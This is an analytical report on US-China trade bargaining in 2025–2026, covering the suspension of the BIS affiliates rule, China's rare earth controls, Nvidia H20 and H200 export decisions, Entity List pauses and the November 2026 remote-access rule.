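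MOFCOM's public explanations leave its motive unclear. On 12 October, a spokesperson described the rare earth controls as a normal refinement of Chinese law, but answered a question about Trump's threats by listing the affiliates rule and other American measures of the previous 20 days (MOFCOM, 2025). Four weeks later, China suspended the controls in exchange for an American concession, which would be unusual for an ordinary legal refinement.

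### The two governments' different starting points

In mid-October, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said he expected China to drop its plans so that the two countries would be "back to where we were a week ago", according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. He defined that position by the agreed tariff levels and the flow of rare earths. The affiliates rule was already in force a week earlier, so returning to that position would have left it in place.

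The Chinese government wanted to return to the situation after the Madrid talks, before the affiliates rule. The Busan result was closer to the Chinese starting point than to Greer's, but the White House did not promise to cancel the Entity List additions of September and October, which MOFCOM had also complained about.

Washington's offers moved in the same direction. At about the time of Greer's remarks, Bessent suggested a tariff truce longer than the usual three months if China halted its rare earth plan, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Floats Longer-Term China Truce After Rare Earths Gambit* (2025). On 26 October, an interviewer asked Bessent about chip exports and limits on Chinese investment, and he replied, "There have been no changes in our export controls" (Ma (2025), in *China will make 'substantial' purchases of U.S. soybeans*). That was literally true, because the affiliates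 rule was still in force. But MOFCOM says the agreement to suspend it came out of the Kuala Lumpur talks, which ended that day.

One would expect this if Washington had hoped to keep the rule and then found that a tariff extension was not enough. The public record contains no sign that Washington was willing to drop the rule before China threatened US rare earth supplies, although negotiators do hold back concessions they have already decided to make, and Bessent may have offered the suspension privately much earlier.

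### The tariff threat as pressure on Beijing

China was also under pressure. Ma reports that Trump's threatened 100 percent tariff would have taken the overall American rate on Chinese goods above 150 percent. In the CBS News interview on 26 October, Bessent said that Trump had made the threat to give the negotiators leverage and that it had given them "a great deal" of it.

Some of China's behaviour supports this. American officials told the Financial Times that they had tried to start talks for 36 hours after the announcements of 9 October, and that Beijing showed interest only after Trump went public. One person said China had wanted Bessent and He to meet after the summit, but then asked for a meeting before it. On 16 October MOFCOM said it would not dismantle its rare earth controls (Trivium China, *MofCom claps back at Bessent and Greer*, 2025), but three weeks later it suspended all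 six announcements. During the talks, Ma (2025) reported that some people on Wall Street thought Beijing had overplayed its hand.

The tariff threat therefore helps explain why China gave up its October 2025 rules, but it is much less useful for explaining why the United States suspended the affiliates rule. If the two threats had cancelled each other out, Washington would have dropped the tariff, Beijing would have dropped its new rules, and the affiliates rule would have survived, roughly as Greer expected. Instead, Washington also had to suspend the affiliates rule, which was already in force. By this rough accounting, China's threat was more powerful, although an exact comparison is impossible because the wider deal also included Chinese promises on soybeans and fentanyl.

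Chinese officials had reason to doubt the tariff threat. Trump had raised tariffs to 145 percent in April and then cut them sharply in May. On 10 October, the historian Chris Miller recalled in *EMERGENCY POD* (Schneider and Ottinger, 2025) how sensitive the White House had been that spring to disruption in the car industry. He thought China would probably tolerate more economic pain than the United States in a contest over manufacturing supplies.

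Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, disagreed in the same discussion. He argued that Washington could threaten to require licences for all chips at 14 nanometres or below, starting on 1 December, the same day as China's rule on foreign-made goods. He thought both requirements would then probably be dropped before taking effect. Both men took the late start date as a sign that Beijing had designed its announcement with negotiations in mind. A delayed start is consistent with coercion, since a threat gives the other government a reason to make concessions only if it still has time to avoid the harm.

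### Nexperia and a second shortage

In October 2025, Western manufacturers stood to lose other Chinese supplies besides rare earths. Nexperia, based in the Netherlands, makes simple, inexpensive chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Its majority owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List, so the affiliates rule extended the American restrictions on Wingtech to Nexperia.

On 30 September, the day after BIS issued the rule, the Dutch government restricted changes to Nexperia's assets and management. China then blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants. Cui says that the Dutch government acted under American pressure and cited the affiliates rule. *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley, says only that a connection is likely. Caixin Global's *US Formally Suspends Sweeping Export Control Rule for One Year* (2025) mentions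 both the rule and concerns about Nexperia's internal governance.

The Nexperia dispute weakens the case that the October 2025 rules alone caused the suspension. Most of those rules had not yet taken effect, while China was already withholding Nexperia's chips. A shortage of either chips or magnets can stop a car factory, so the White House had two reasons to settle quickly. Suspending the affiliates rule also lifted the US restriction that Nexperia faced because of its ownership, which made the dispute easier to resolve.

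The dispute also showed how much trouble the rule could cause without any Chinese rare earth threat. Within a day, the rule affected an important supplier in an allied country. Even if MOFCOM had announced nothing on 9 October, Washington might have had to exempt Nexperia or narrow the rule.

But that would have been much narrower than suspending the rule for everyone, and the official accounts treat the two disputes separately. Bessent and MOFCOM both paired the affiliates rule with the rare earth measures, while the White House listed China's promise on Nexperia separately. According to Caixin Global, China exempted Nexperia's chips for civilian use on 9 November, the day before the American suspension began. The Nexperia dispute probably made Washington more willing to compromise, but the rare earth threat remains the better explanation for the suspension.

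### Whether a deal would have come anyway

Trump and Xi would probably have reached some agreement in autumn 2025 even without the October rules. Their tariff truce was due to expire on 10 November, and Bessent had said in Madrid that the next talks might extend it by another 90 days. China had stopped buying American soybeans, which was hurting farmers, and both governments were preparing for a summit. The New York Times report describes the Busan terms as largely a return to an earlier truce.

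It is harder to show that such an agreement would have included the affiliates rule. At the Madrid talks, Chinese negotiators demanded several concessions in return for a deal over TikTok, including the removal of American technology controls. Bessent said the American team had "disabused them of the notion that we had room for big gives". The team also warned that China could lose the summit if the talks failed, according to a source familiar with them. Washington got its TikTok framework without removing any existing controls.

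In Madrid, Washington already had most of the aims that supposedly made a deal inevitable, yet it refused to remove export controls. In London in June, when rare earth supplies were at stake, it had lifted its restrictions on chip design software. The new rare earth threat is the most obvious difference between Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. But two earlier rounds of talks are a small sample, and the cases differed in other ways. A four-week-old rule was easier to remove than controls dating from 2022, and after Bessent's promise in Madrid, the Chinese could complain that Washington had broken its word.

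The United States also seems to have made separate concessions for its other aims. Bessent said the United States lowered tariffs in return for China's cooperation on fentanyl, and each government suspended its port fees in exchange for the other doing the same. The exchange for soybeans is less clear, because MOFCOM's account contains no purchase commitment and the White House didn't say what the United States gave for it. But no official account ties the affiliates rule to soybeans.

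If MOFCOM had announced nothing on 9 October, the two governments would most likely have held a summit and extended the tariff truce, and the affiliates rule would have stayed in force, perhaps with an exemption for Nexperia. The full suspension probably would not have happened at that time without the October 2025 rules, but they were probably not sufficient on their own. Divisions in Washington, the summit and the Nexperia dispute all made it easier for the US to give up the rule. Coercion explains why Washington was willing to negotiate over the rule, but the exchange itself is better described as reciprocal, since each government suspended a recent measure for a year and kept the right to restore it.

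### Why the suspension covered every country

The affiliates rule applied worldwide, and BIS suspended it worldwide, even though the White House presented the suspension as part of its bargain with China, as Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) notes. If the US government had valued the rule highly and was conceding only what it had to, it might have suspended the rule for affiliates of Chinese firms and kept it for affiliates of Russian and Iranian ones.

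Exempting only the affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms would have been possible but awkward. Because many of these affiliates operate in other countries, BIS would have had to base the exemption on the nationality of their blacklisted owners. It would also have needed a rule for companies partly owned by both Chinese and Russian blacklisted firms. And it would have had to state in US regulations that blacklisted Chinese firms deserved easier treatment than others, which would have been embarrassing for a security agency. Suspending the whole rule was simpler, and BIS had only eleven days between Bessent's announcement and the promised start of the suspension.

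The breadth of the suspension suggests that the administration put convenience, and probably relief for exporters, ahead of keeping the rule for other countries. This is some evidence that Chinese coercion was not the only cause, because China had no obvious reason to insist on relief for Russian or Iranian firms. It is also consistent with the Commerce Department valuing the rule much more than the officials who negotiated its suspension did.

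### Ending one rule and changing chip policy

Accounts of the Busan truce often merge the claim that the Chinese threat led the US to suspend the affiliates rule with the claim that it changed American policy on chips. There is good evidence for the first claim, but the second needs separate evidence because the affiliates rule was not specifically a chip control. It determined which companies the existing lists covered, for everything from aircraft parts to software, and did not set limits on how powerful a chip American firms could sell to China.

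The suspension made some chip sales easier. An unlisted subsidiary of a listed Chinese company could again buy chips that could generally be exported to China without a licence. But the limits on advanced processors depend on the product and its destination as well as the buyer, so the subsidiary still could not freely import Nvidia's best chips.

US chip policy had also begun to loosen before the October 2025 rules existed. Export Compliance Daily's *Lutnick China Export Controls on Table in Stockholm* (2025) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that Washington had offered to lift its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 in return for magnets. If rare earth pressure helped bring about that offer, it came from China's April 2025 controls. The day before the Busan meeting, Trump said he would raise the sale of a more powerful Nvidia chip with Xi, according to German Marshall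 Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* (2025). But neither government's published terms included AI chips.

Padilla made the broader claim to the New York Times that export controls had "become a tradable item in the relationship". The suspension supports this, although Cui dates the change to the London talks in June. But the suspension does not show that Washington would trade every control, and the affiliates rule was unusually easy to trade. The rule was new, unpopular with exporters and poorly coordinated inside the administration, and Washington could suspend it without approving any advanced chip sales.

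McGuire had warned on 10 October against bargaining with measures that the United States needed for its security. If it withdrew such a measure in return for rare earths, McGuire argued, it might be unable to use the measure again, because China could repeat the same threat. The United States could avoid this by making new threats that it was willing to drop, such as the 100 percent tariff. It later dropped that tariff and also suspended the affiliates rule.

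## Whether looser AI chip sales were part of the price

Neither government's published account of the Busan truce mentions AI chips, so any evidence of a trade has to come from the chip decisions. The Trump administration loosened its limits on sales to China twice, for Nvidia's H20 in July 2025 and for the much faster H200 that December. Either decision would count as part of a trade for rare earths if Washington offered the chips in return for a Chinese action and would otherwise have blocked the sales. Evidence that Beijing wanted the chips would strengthen the case.

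### How the chips compare

BIS calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's speed by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia lists the H20's speed as 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 296 × 8, or 2,368. The table uses the same calculation for the H200 and the B200, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

| Chip | TPP | Multiple of the H20 | US policy on sales to China |
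|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 1 | Licences available again since summer 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 6.7 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 15 | No direct exports |

TPP does not measure memory, which is the H20's strength. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a research note on the July 2025 decision, explains that Nvidia cut the chip's computing power but improved its memory. The H20 is therefore poorly suited to training large AI models but good at inference, which means running them after training. The H200 is useful for both, so allowing its sale was a much larger step.

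### The H20 restriction and its reversal

On 9 April 2025, five days after China began requiring licences for seven rare earths, the administration sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter restricting the H20. Officials said that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer and that the restriction would last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). Nvidia expected to lose $15 billion in revenue. Rhodium Group notes that by July BIS had still not published a rule to follow the letter.

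Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences.

In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD accepted a financial condition for selling the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in China, agreeing to give the US government 15 percent of the revenue (Fortune, 2025). Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" that other industries might copy. It was a deal with two companies, whereas the government later permitted H200 sales through a published regulation.

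### What Lutnick and Bessent said about magnets

In June 2025, just after the London talks, a senator asked Bessent about a report that Washington might offer China chips. "There is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths," he replied, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals* (2025). He cited the H20 restriction as evidence that the administration was doing the opposite.

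A month later, on 15 July, Bessent gave a different account, describing the H20 restriction as "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". When the interviewer asked again about a quid pro quo, he said it was "all part of a mosaic" in which each country had things the other wanted. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, also described the decision as part of the overall trade negotiation.

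Lutnick was more specific about the resumed chip sales, telling Reuters "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," according to The Sun Malaysia's *Nvidia's AI chip resumption to China tied to rare earths talks*. In a CNBC exchange transcribed by Wccftech, he said the United States had told the Chinese "in the magnets deal" that it would start selling the chips again. On 23 July he added that Trump had decided China could buy the chips "if things are going well with China", Export Compliance Daily reported.

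Both men had reasons to say this whether or not it was true. Members of Congress from both parties were questioning the decision, and it was easier to defend a sale made in exchange for magnets than one that Nvidia had asked for. Rhodium Group points out that officials had never before described the April restriction as a bargaining chip. But the new account also created problems for them, because it contradicted what Bessent had told the Senate and invited the charge that the US would now trade away security controls. Padilla, the former export control official, made that charge at once. He wrote that China had been trying for more than 40 years to make such controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded".

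The administration could have restricted the H20 for security reasons in April and then traded the restriction away in June, so its original motive does little to show whether a trade took place.

The sequence of events leaves more room for doubt. BIS withdrew its chip design software letters on 2 July, but Nvidia got its assurance only on 14 July, just after Huang met Trump. If the London talks had already settled the matter, the delay is odd. Lutnick's condition that things go well with China could explain it, because magnet shipments were recovering only gradually. Huang's persuasion of Trump could also explain it. A July letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), which objected to mixing trade and security policy, cited a New York Times article on how Huang had won Trump over.

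Beijing did not confirm an exchange either. When a reporter asked about the H20 on 15 July, a foreign ministry spokesperson repeated China's general objection to using technology and trade as weapons. China may have offered more than magnets. The day before the H20 announcement, its competition regulator conditionally approved Synopsys's takeover of the engineering firm Ansys. Synopsys was one of the companies that had received a software letter, and Rhodium Group suspects that the approval was a reward for American restraint on design software.

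The United States probably let H20 sales resume partly to restore rare earth supplies in the summer of 2025. Lutnick and Bessent both said so, CSIS counts the licences among the terms of the June deal, and the administration had presented the restriction as a security measure until magnets ran short. The pressure came from China's April 2025 controls, not its October 2025 rules. The concession was fairly small, since Chinese companies regained a chip they had been free to buy until 9 April. Bessent said in August that Washington could negotiate over the H20 because it raised no national security issues, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent Nvidia AMD Chip Arrangement Could Be Beta Test* (2025).

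### The H200 decision

The order of events is different for the H200. China suspended its October 2025 rules on 7 November. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that American officials were having early discussions about selling the H200 to China. On 24 November Lutnick said Trump was hearing from "lots of different advisers" and would make the decision himself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025).

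Trump announced his decision on 8 December, a month after the Chinese suspension. Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD its equivalent, the MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security carried out the decision through a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which took effect on 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence, but the rule replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

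The easier review covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. It also has several conditions:

- The exporter must certify that American customers will still have enough chips, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.
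- The Chinese buyer must have compliance procedures for screening its own customers, and there must be safeguards against misuse by remote users.
- The chips must leave from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that BIS still presumes it will refuse applications to send the same chips to China from abroad.

Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the last condition requires Nvidia to bring the chips into the United States, where the government collects a 25 percent import tariff, and then send them back across the Pacific. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the fee is an import tariff. The rule's conditions applied to the seller and the buyer, and none depended on China delivering rare earths.

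Trump said that Nvidia's top products would stay off limits. The TPP ceiling keeps them off limits in practice because it lies between the H200 and the B200. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that the Blackwell line was still banned from direct export to China in July 2026. Before the Busan meeting, Trump had talked of raising a more powerful chip with Xi, which gave Beijing an opening to ask for one. Blackwell would have been the obvious choice if China could have used its rare earth leverage to obtain any American chip.

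### Washington's own reasons for selling

The administration had several other motives for both decisions. These matter because allowing chip sales would be only a small concession if the administration already wanted them.

Nvidia's lobbying seems to be the best explanation for the timing. China accounted for $17 billion, or 13 percent, of Nvidia's sales in the year before the H20 restriction, which gave the company a strong reason to lobby. The H20 assurance came four days after Huang visited the White House, and the January 2026 rule came after months of further lobbying, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. That report also calls the H200 arrangement an agreement "negotiated by Washington and Beijing". Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) instead describes a deal between Huang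 and Trump. The second account fits the public record better, because in late November Lutnick was still describing the decision as one the United States had yet to make.

The most developed policy argument for looser sales was that older chips would keep Chinese developers on American technology. Programmers who use Nvidia chips also rely on Nvidia's software, which makes it hard to switch to Huawei. Lutnick said Washington should sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", as Fortune (2025) reported. Bessent worried that Huawei would otherwise supply data centres around the world. Rhodium Group calls the approach a "sliding scale", in which the United States permits better chips as China's own improve. The Biden administration had preferred to fix a limit and let the gap grow.

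This argument works better for the H20 than for the H200. In July 2025 Bessent suggested that Washington could permit the H20 because Huawei already had an equivalent chip. Rhodium Group doubted whether Huawei could make enough of them, since the American government's internal estimate was 200,000 Ascend chips that year. The H200 would have failed Bessent's test. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) put it at least a generation ahead of China's best technology. In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, Kessler nevertheless defended the H200 sales in similar terms, saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

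Government revenue can't explain the H20 reversal, because the 15 percent deal came a month after it. Revenue may have mattered more for the H200, whose announcement included the 25 percent fee from the start. Trump said the sales would benefit American taxpayers, jobs and manufacturing, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. But Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and a 25 percent fee on those sales would be $600 million. The government is unlikely to have reversed a major security policy for so little, although officials may have hoped for much larger sales.

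The last motive is goodwill towards Xi. In July 2025 Bessent was preparing for a possible summit that autumn, and by December Trump was looking ahead to his visit to Beijing. Bloomberg Government asked at the time how far he would go to steady relations. But with a summit every few months, almost any decision would have fallen shortly before one, so the timing is weak evidence of motive. Goodwill is also hard to separate from rare earths, because Trump wanted good relations partly to keep China from cutting off supplies that American factories needed. China's leverage may therefore have encouraged him to make concessions even without a specific bargain.

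### Licences, stockpiles and deliveries

China responded coolly to the H200. Even before BIS issued its rule in January 2026, Sacks had said that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). By May, the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy it, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had not delivered any. In July, Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun in a "trivial" quantity.

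American officials apparently wanted H200 sales to China more than the Chinese government did. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

Beijing then began to ration the chips. In July, Chinese officials told companies that they could seek permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models, but that they should use Chinese processors first for inference. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. In August, ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under case-by-case import licences. Tom's Hardware reported in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* that most of the chips Washington had licensed had to stay outside the mainland, and that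 Hong Kong lacked the electricity to run them.

The best figures on American licensing come from documents the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026. The figures cover the H200 and AMD's equivalent.

| Stage | Number of chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to export | more than 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| BIS approved | about 879,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
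| Nvidia H200s in storage in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | Early November 2026 |
| H200s in the hands of several large Chinese firms | about 10,000 each | Early November 2026 |

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four companies as linked to the Chinese military. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said that such companies had received over 30 percent of the AI chips sent to China, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report. The four companies account for 31 percent of the chips approved in the documents, but most of the approved chips had probably not arrived.

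The last two rows of the table come from anonymous sources in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report, published by AsiaOne. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. In July Kessler described shipments to the mainland and Hong Kong as trivial, so almost all the stored chips must have arrived later. If Nvidia had sold 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion in the following quarter, each would have sold for only $4,000. Yet an eight-chip server cost roughly $300,000 in China in late 2025, or about $38,000 per chip. Either the stockpile is smaller than Reuters' sources believe, or Nvidia had not yet counted most of it as sold.

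At $38,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for about 63,000 chips. This estimate is rough because a server's price includes other parts and the seller's margin, but it fits the reports of about 10,000 chips each for several companies. Deliveries to the mainland by late 2026 were therefore probably in the tens of thousands, a small fraction of what BIS had approved.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. The American licensing policy remained in place, and Kress gave no reason for the halt. Huang had resigned the week before, and BIS had issued its remote-access rule the previous day. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia's new chair spoke of "national security dynamics" changing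 the market.

### What Beijing's reluctance implies

Beijing held back most of the H200s, although a government that had used its rare earth leverage to obtain them would normally be expected to let them in. Demand from Chinese companies was strong enough to triple the price of an H200 server on the unofficial market within a year. Three of those companies also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia product that US rules allow. The obstacle was official concern about depending on American technology, which Rhodium Group had predicted in 2025. It noted that Chinese energy efficiency rules from 2024 already technically barred new H20 installations, although Beijing might not enforce those rules.

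This reluctance could still be consistent with a bargain. Beijing might have wanted the precedent of a relaxed control more than the chips themselves, or hoped for Blackwell chips and regarded the H200 as a poor substitute. Or it may have wanted the chips in autumn 2025 and changed its mind as Chinese processors improved. Rationing also suggests that officials saw some value in the H200, at least for training. But there is little positive evidence for any of these explanations, and each would also have to account for why Washington was still debating the sale after China had suspended its rules.

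H200 sales were probably not part of the deal that produced the November 2025 suspensions. China had already acted before the H200 decision, no published term or official explanation connected the chip to rare earths, and Beijing turned away most of the supply. Fishman's account of an American retreat under rare earth pressure fits the H20 much better. Nvidia's lobbying and the administration's belief in selling American technology are enough to explain the H200 decision. Rare earths at most added to Trump's wish to please Xi.

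H200 sales can keep China dependent, as Camba argues, only if Chinese companies can buy the chips. Beijing's import limits protected the market that the sales were meant to take from Huawei. They also weakened any American threat to withdraw the H200, since China was already doing without most of the chips Washington had approved.

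## Whether Washington has held back new chip controls since the truce

If fear of losing rare earths deters Washington, it should have imposed only a few mild new controls on China after the Busan truce. It roughly followed that pattern until November 2026, when the administration issued the remote-access rule three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The rule was the most important new compute control since the truce.

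### The measures that Washington shelved

The first reports of restraint came within weeks of the truce. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the administration had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon, a long hacking campaign against telecoms networks. The newspaper's sources also said there would be no major new export controls against China, according to a Reuters summary carried by Malay Mail (2025). This comes close to the promise Levin describes, but the sources were describing American policy, which Washington could change without breaking a promise.

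Later that month the US trade representative's office finished an investigation of China's chip industry. The office accused China of unfair practices but put off any additional tariffs until at least mid-2027, as Bloomberg Government's *US Holds Off on New Chinese Chip Tariffs Amid Trump-Xi Truce* (2025) reported.

A Reuters report of February 2026, published by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, gave a longer list of shelved measures:

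- a ban on China Telecom's operations in the United States
- restrictions on selling Chinese equipment to American data centres
- a ban on sales of routers made by TP-Link, a California company spun off from a Chinese one
- a ban on the American internet business of China Unicom and China Mobile
- a ban on Chinese electric trucks and buses.

Two sources said that after the truce, Commerce Department leaders told the office that polices foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia". The department replied that it was actively using its powers against such threats.

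All five measures would have kept Chinese companies or products out of the American market, not limited sales of American chips, so their delay is better evidence of Washington's general caution than of its approach to compute controls. The truce doesn't fully explain the delay. For much of 2025 Kessler, the head of BIS, had been slow to advance the measures, saying that he needed support from the White House and Lutnick. The administration had also frozen new export controls by July, so its caution began before the October 2025 rules, though not before the April 2025 controls.

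Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, told Reuters that rare earths were a large part of the reason Washington had held back. She said Beijing has leverage and is willing to use it, which "ties the president's hands". Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that by holding back, the United States was letting Beijing gain new leverage over American telecoms networks and data centres while trying to escape another Chinese chokepoint.

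### The Entity List since 2023

The Entity List gives a better test, because BIS had been adding Chinese organisations to it regularly for years.

| Period | Chinese additions |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 154 (about 39 a quarter) |
| 2024 | 264 (66 a quarter) |
| January to March 2025 | 53 in March, plus others in January |
| April to June 2025 | 0 |
| July to September 2025 | 23 |
| October to December 2025 | 16, all on 8 October |
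| January to mid-June 2026 | 0 |

The yearly totals are the CSIS figures. The averages hide large differences between quarters, since BIS listed 140 organisations on a single day in December 2024. The March 2025 number comes from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 82 More Entities*, and the October one from Cui Fan. For September, Thomson Reuters' *U.S. expands entity list to counter military support and trade diversion* (2025) counts 23 Chinese additions. Cui counted 11 more on 16 September, but these were probably not new listings, because the September rule also corrected typographical errors in 11 existing Chinese entries.

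CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) calls the halt since October 2025 a sharp break with years of American policy. According to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2026), US officials had approved listings for DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, and CXMT, a Chinese memory chip manufacturer, but had not published them by June. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay.

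On 10 November 2025, the day the suspension of the affiliates rule began, BIS removed one organisation listed under China from the Entity List. KPMG's *U.S. BIS removes entity, aliases from Entity List* (2025) gives the official reason as a promise of better compliance, so the date may be a coincidence.

The table shows two long pauses, each after a Chinese rare earth measure. The first followed the April 2025 controls and ended with the burst of American measures that September, and the second followed the October 2025 rules. This pattern fits deterrence well, but trade talks and summit preparations were also under way during both pauses, and an administration that wanted those to succeed might have stopped listing companies for that reason alone.

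The pause in new listings matters more while the affiliates rule is suspended, because BIS can restrict a listed firm's new subsidiaries only by adding them to the list. CSIS makes the general point that buyers keep moving to new intermediaries, so a list that doesn't grow covers fewer of the relevant companies over time.

### The June 2026 lists and the DeepSeek ban

Washington did take some measures against Chinese companies in 2026. Under a law known as Section 1260H, the Pentagon keeps a list of companies operating in the United States that it considers linked to China's military. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced an update to the list on 13 February and then rescinded it. In June, after the Beijing summit, the Pentagon published an expanded list.

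Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List* names Alibaba, Baidu and two solar manufacturers, JA Solar and Trina Solar, among the listed companies. The main direct effect of a listing is that the Pentagon may not sign new contracts with the company or its subsidiaries from 30 June 2026. Alibaba will probably lose little business from this, though other customers may be wary of a company labelled as military. A listing is not a sanction, and it doesn't stop anyone selling chips to the company.

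China responded with lists of its own on 22 June. MOFCOM put ten American companies on its export control list. Eight of them, including Red Cat, Teal Drones and Oshkosh Defense, make drones or other military equipment. The other two are MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). China's finance ministry also banned government purchases of products made by 46 American entities, including parts of Lockheed Martin and Boeing's defence business.

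MOFCOM cited national security and non-proliferation, but the timing suggests retaliation. If so, it was restrained. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had added biotech and consumer technology companies, while the Chinese announcements did not cover those industries. Several of the defence contractors were already on China's unreliable entity list. Car factories kept their access to magnets. The two rare earth companies are the exception to this restraint, because they are among the firms Washington hopes will replace Chinese suppliers.

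By then Beijing was using such lists much more, mainly against Japanese companies. Sinolytics (2026), a consultancy, counted 39 active entries on China's export control and watch lists in January and 136 in June. Japanese companies, which had never been on the lists before, accounted for 80 of the 97 new entries. Listing lets Beijing punish particular companies without cutting off a whole country, so it can now respond to a small American measure proportionately.

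In October 2026 Washington banned government agencies from using DeepSeek. The Chinese foreign ministry objected that the United States was overstretching the concept of national security, Global Times reported. DeepSeek lost few customers outside the American government because of the ban. In June of that year, officials had approved adding the company to the Entity List but left the decision unpublished. The listing would have restricted DeepSeek's access to American technology everywhere.

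### How the remote-access rule works

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent remote access to American chips that exporters were barred from shipping to it. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 BIS opinion, which held that providing computing power over a network is not an export. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips and rent access to a company in Beijing, as long as the chips stayed in Malaysia.

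The remote-access rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on 16 November and brought into force on 19 November, regulates the supply of chips to data centres rather than declaring rental to be an export. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone shipping advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS will decide applications case by case.

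The test depends on where the customer's parent company is based, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. Data centres and chip suppliers must find out who owns their customers, much as exporters had to under the affiliates rule.

A volume is significant if the chips involved exceed 12 million units of TPP in total. Another law firm briefing, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that operators must also count "linked" data centres together, meaning sites networked to share work and data as if they were one.

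The rule continues to apply after the first sale. If a Thai operator buys chips for local customers and a year later rents most of them to a Chinese company, it then needs a licence, even if it had no such plan when it bought the chips. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove this requirement, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content doesn't apply.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says BIS also made "contestable" statements about whether earlier rentals of this kind were legal, so some operators may face questions about past business too.

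An exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS considers these systems less dangerous than training advanced AI models. The exemption should help Chinese internet companies such as ByteDance, which recommend videos to huge audiences abroad, but those companies also train AI models. BIS will find it hard to check which purpose they are using a rented chip for.

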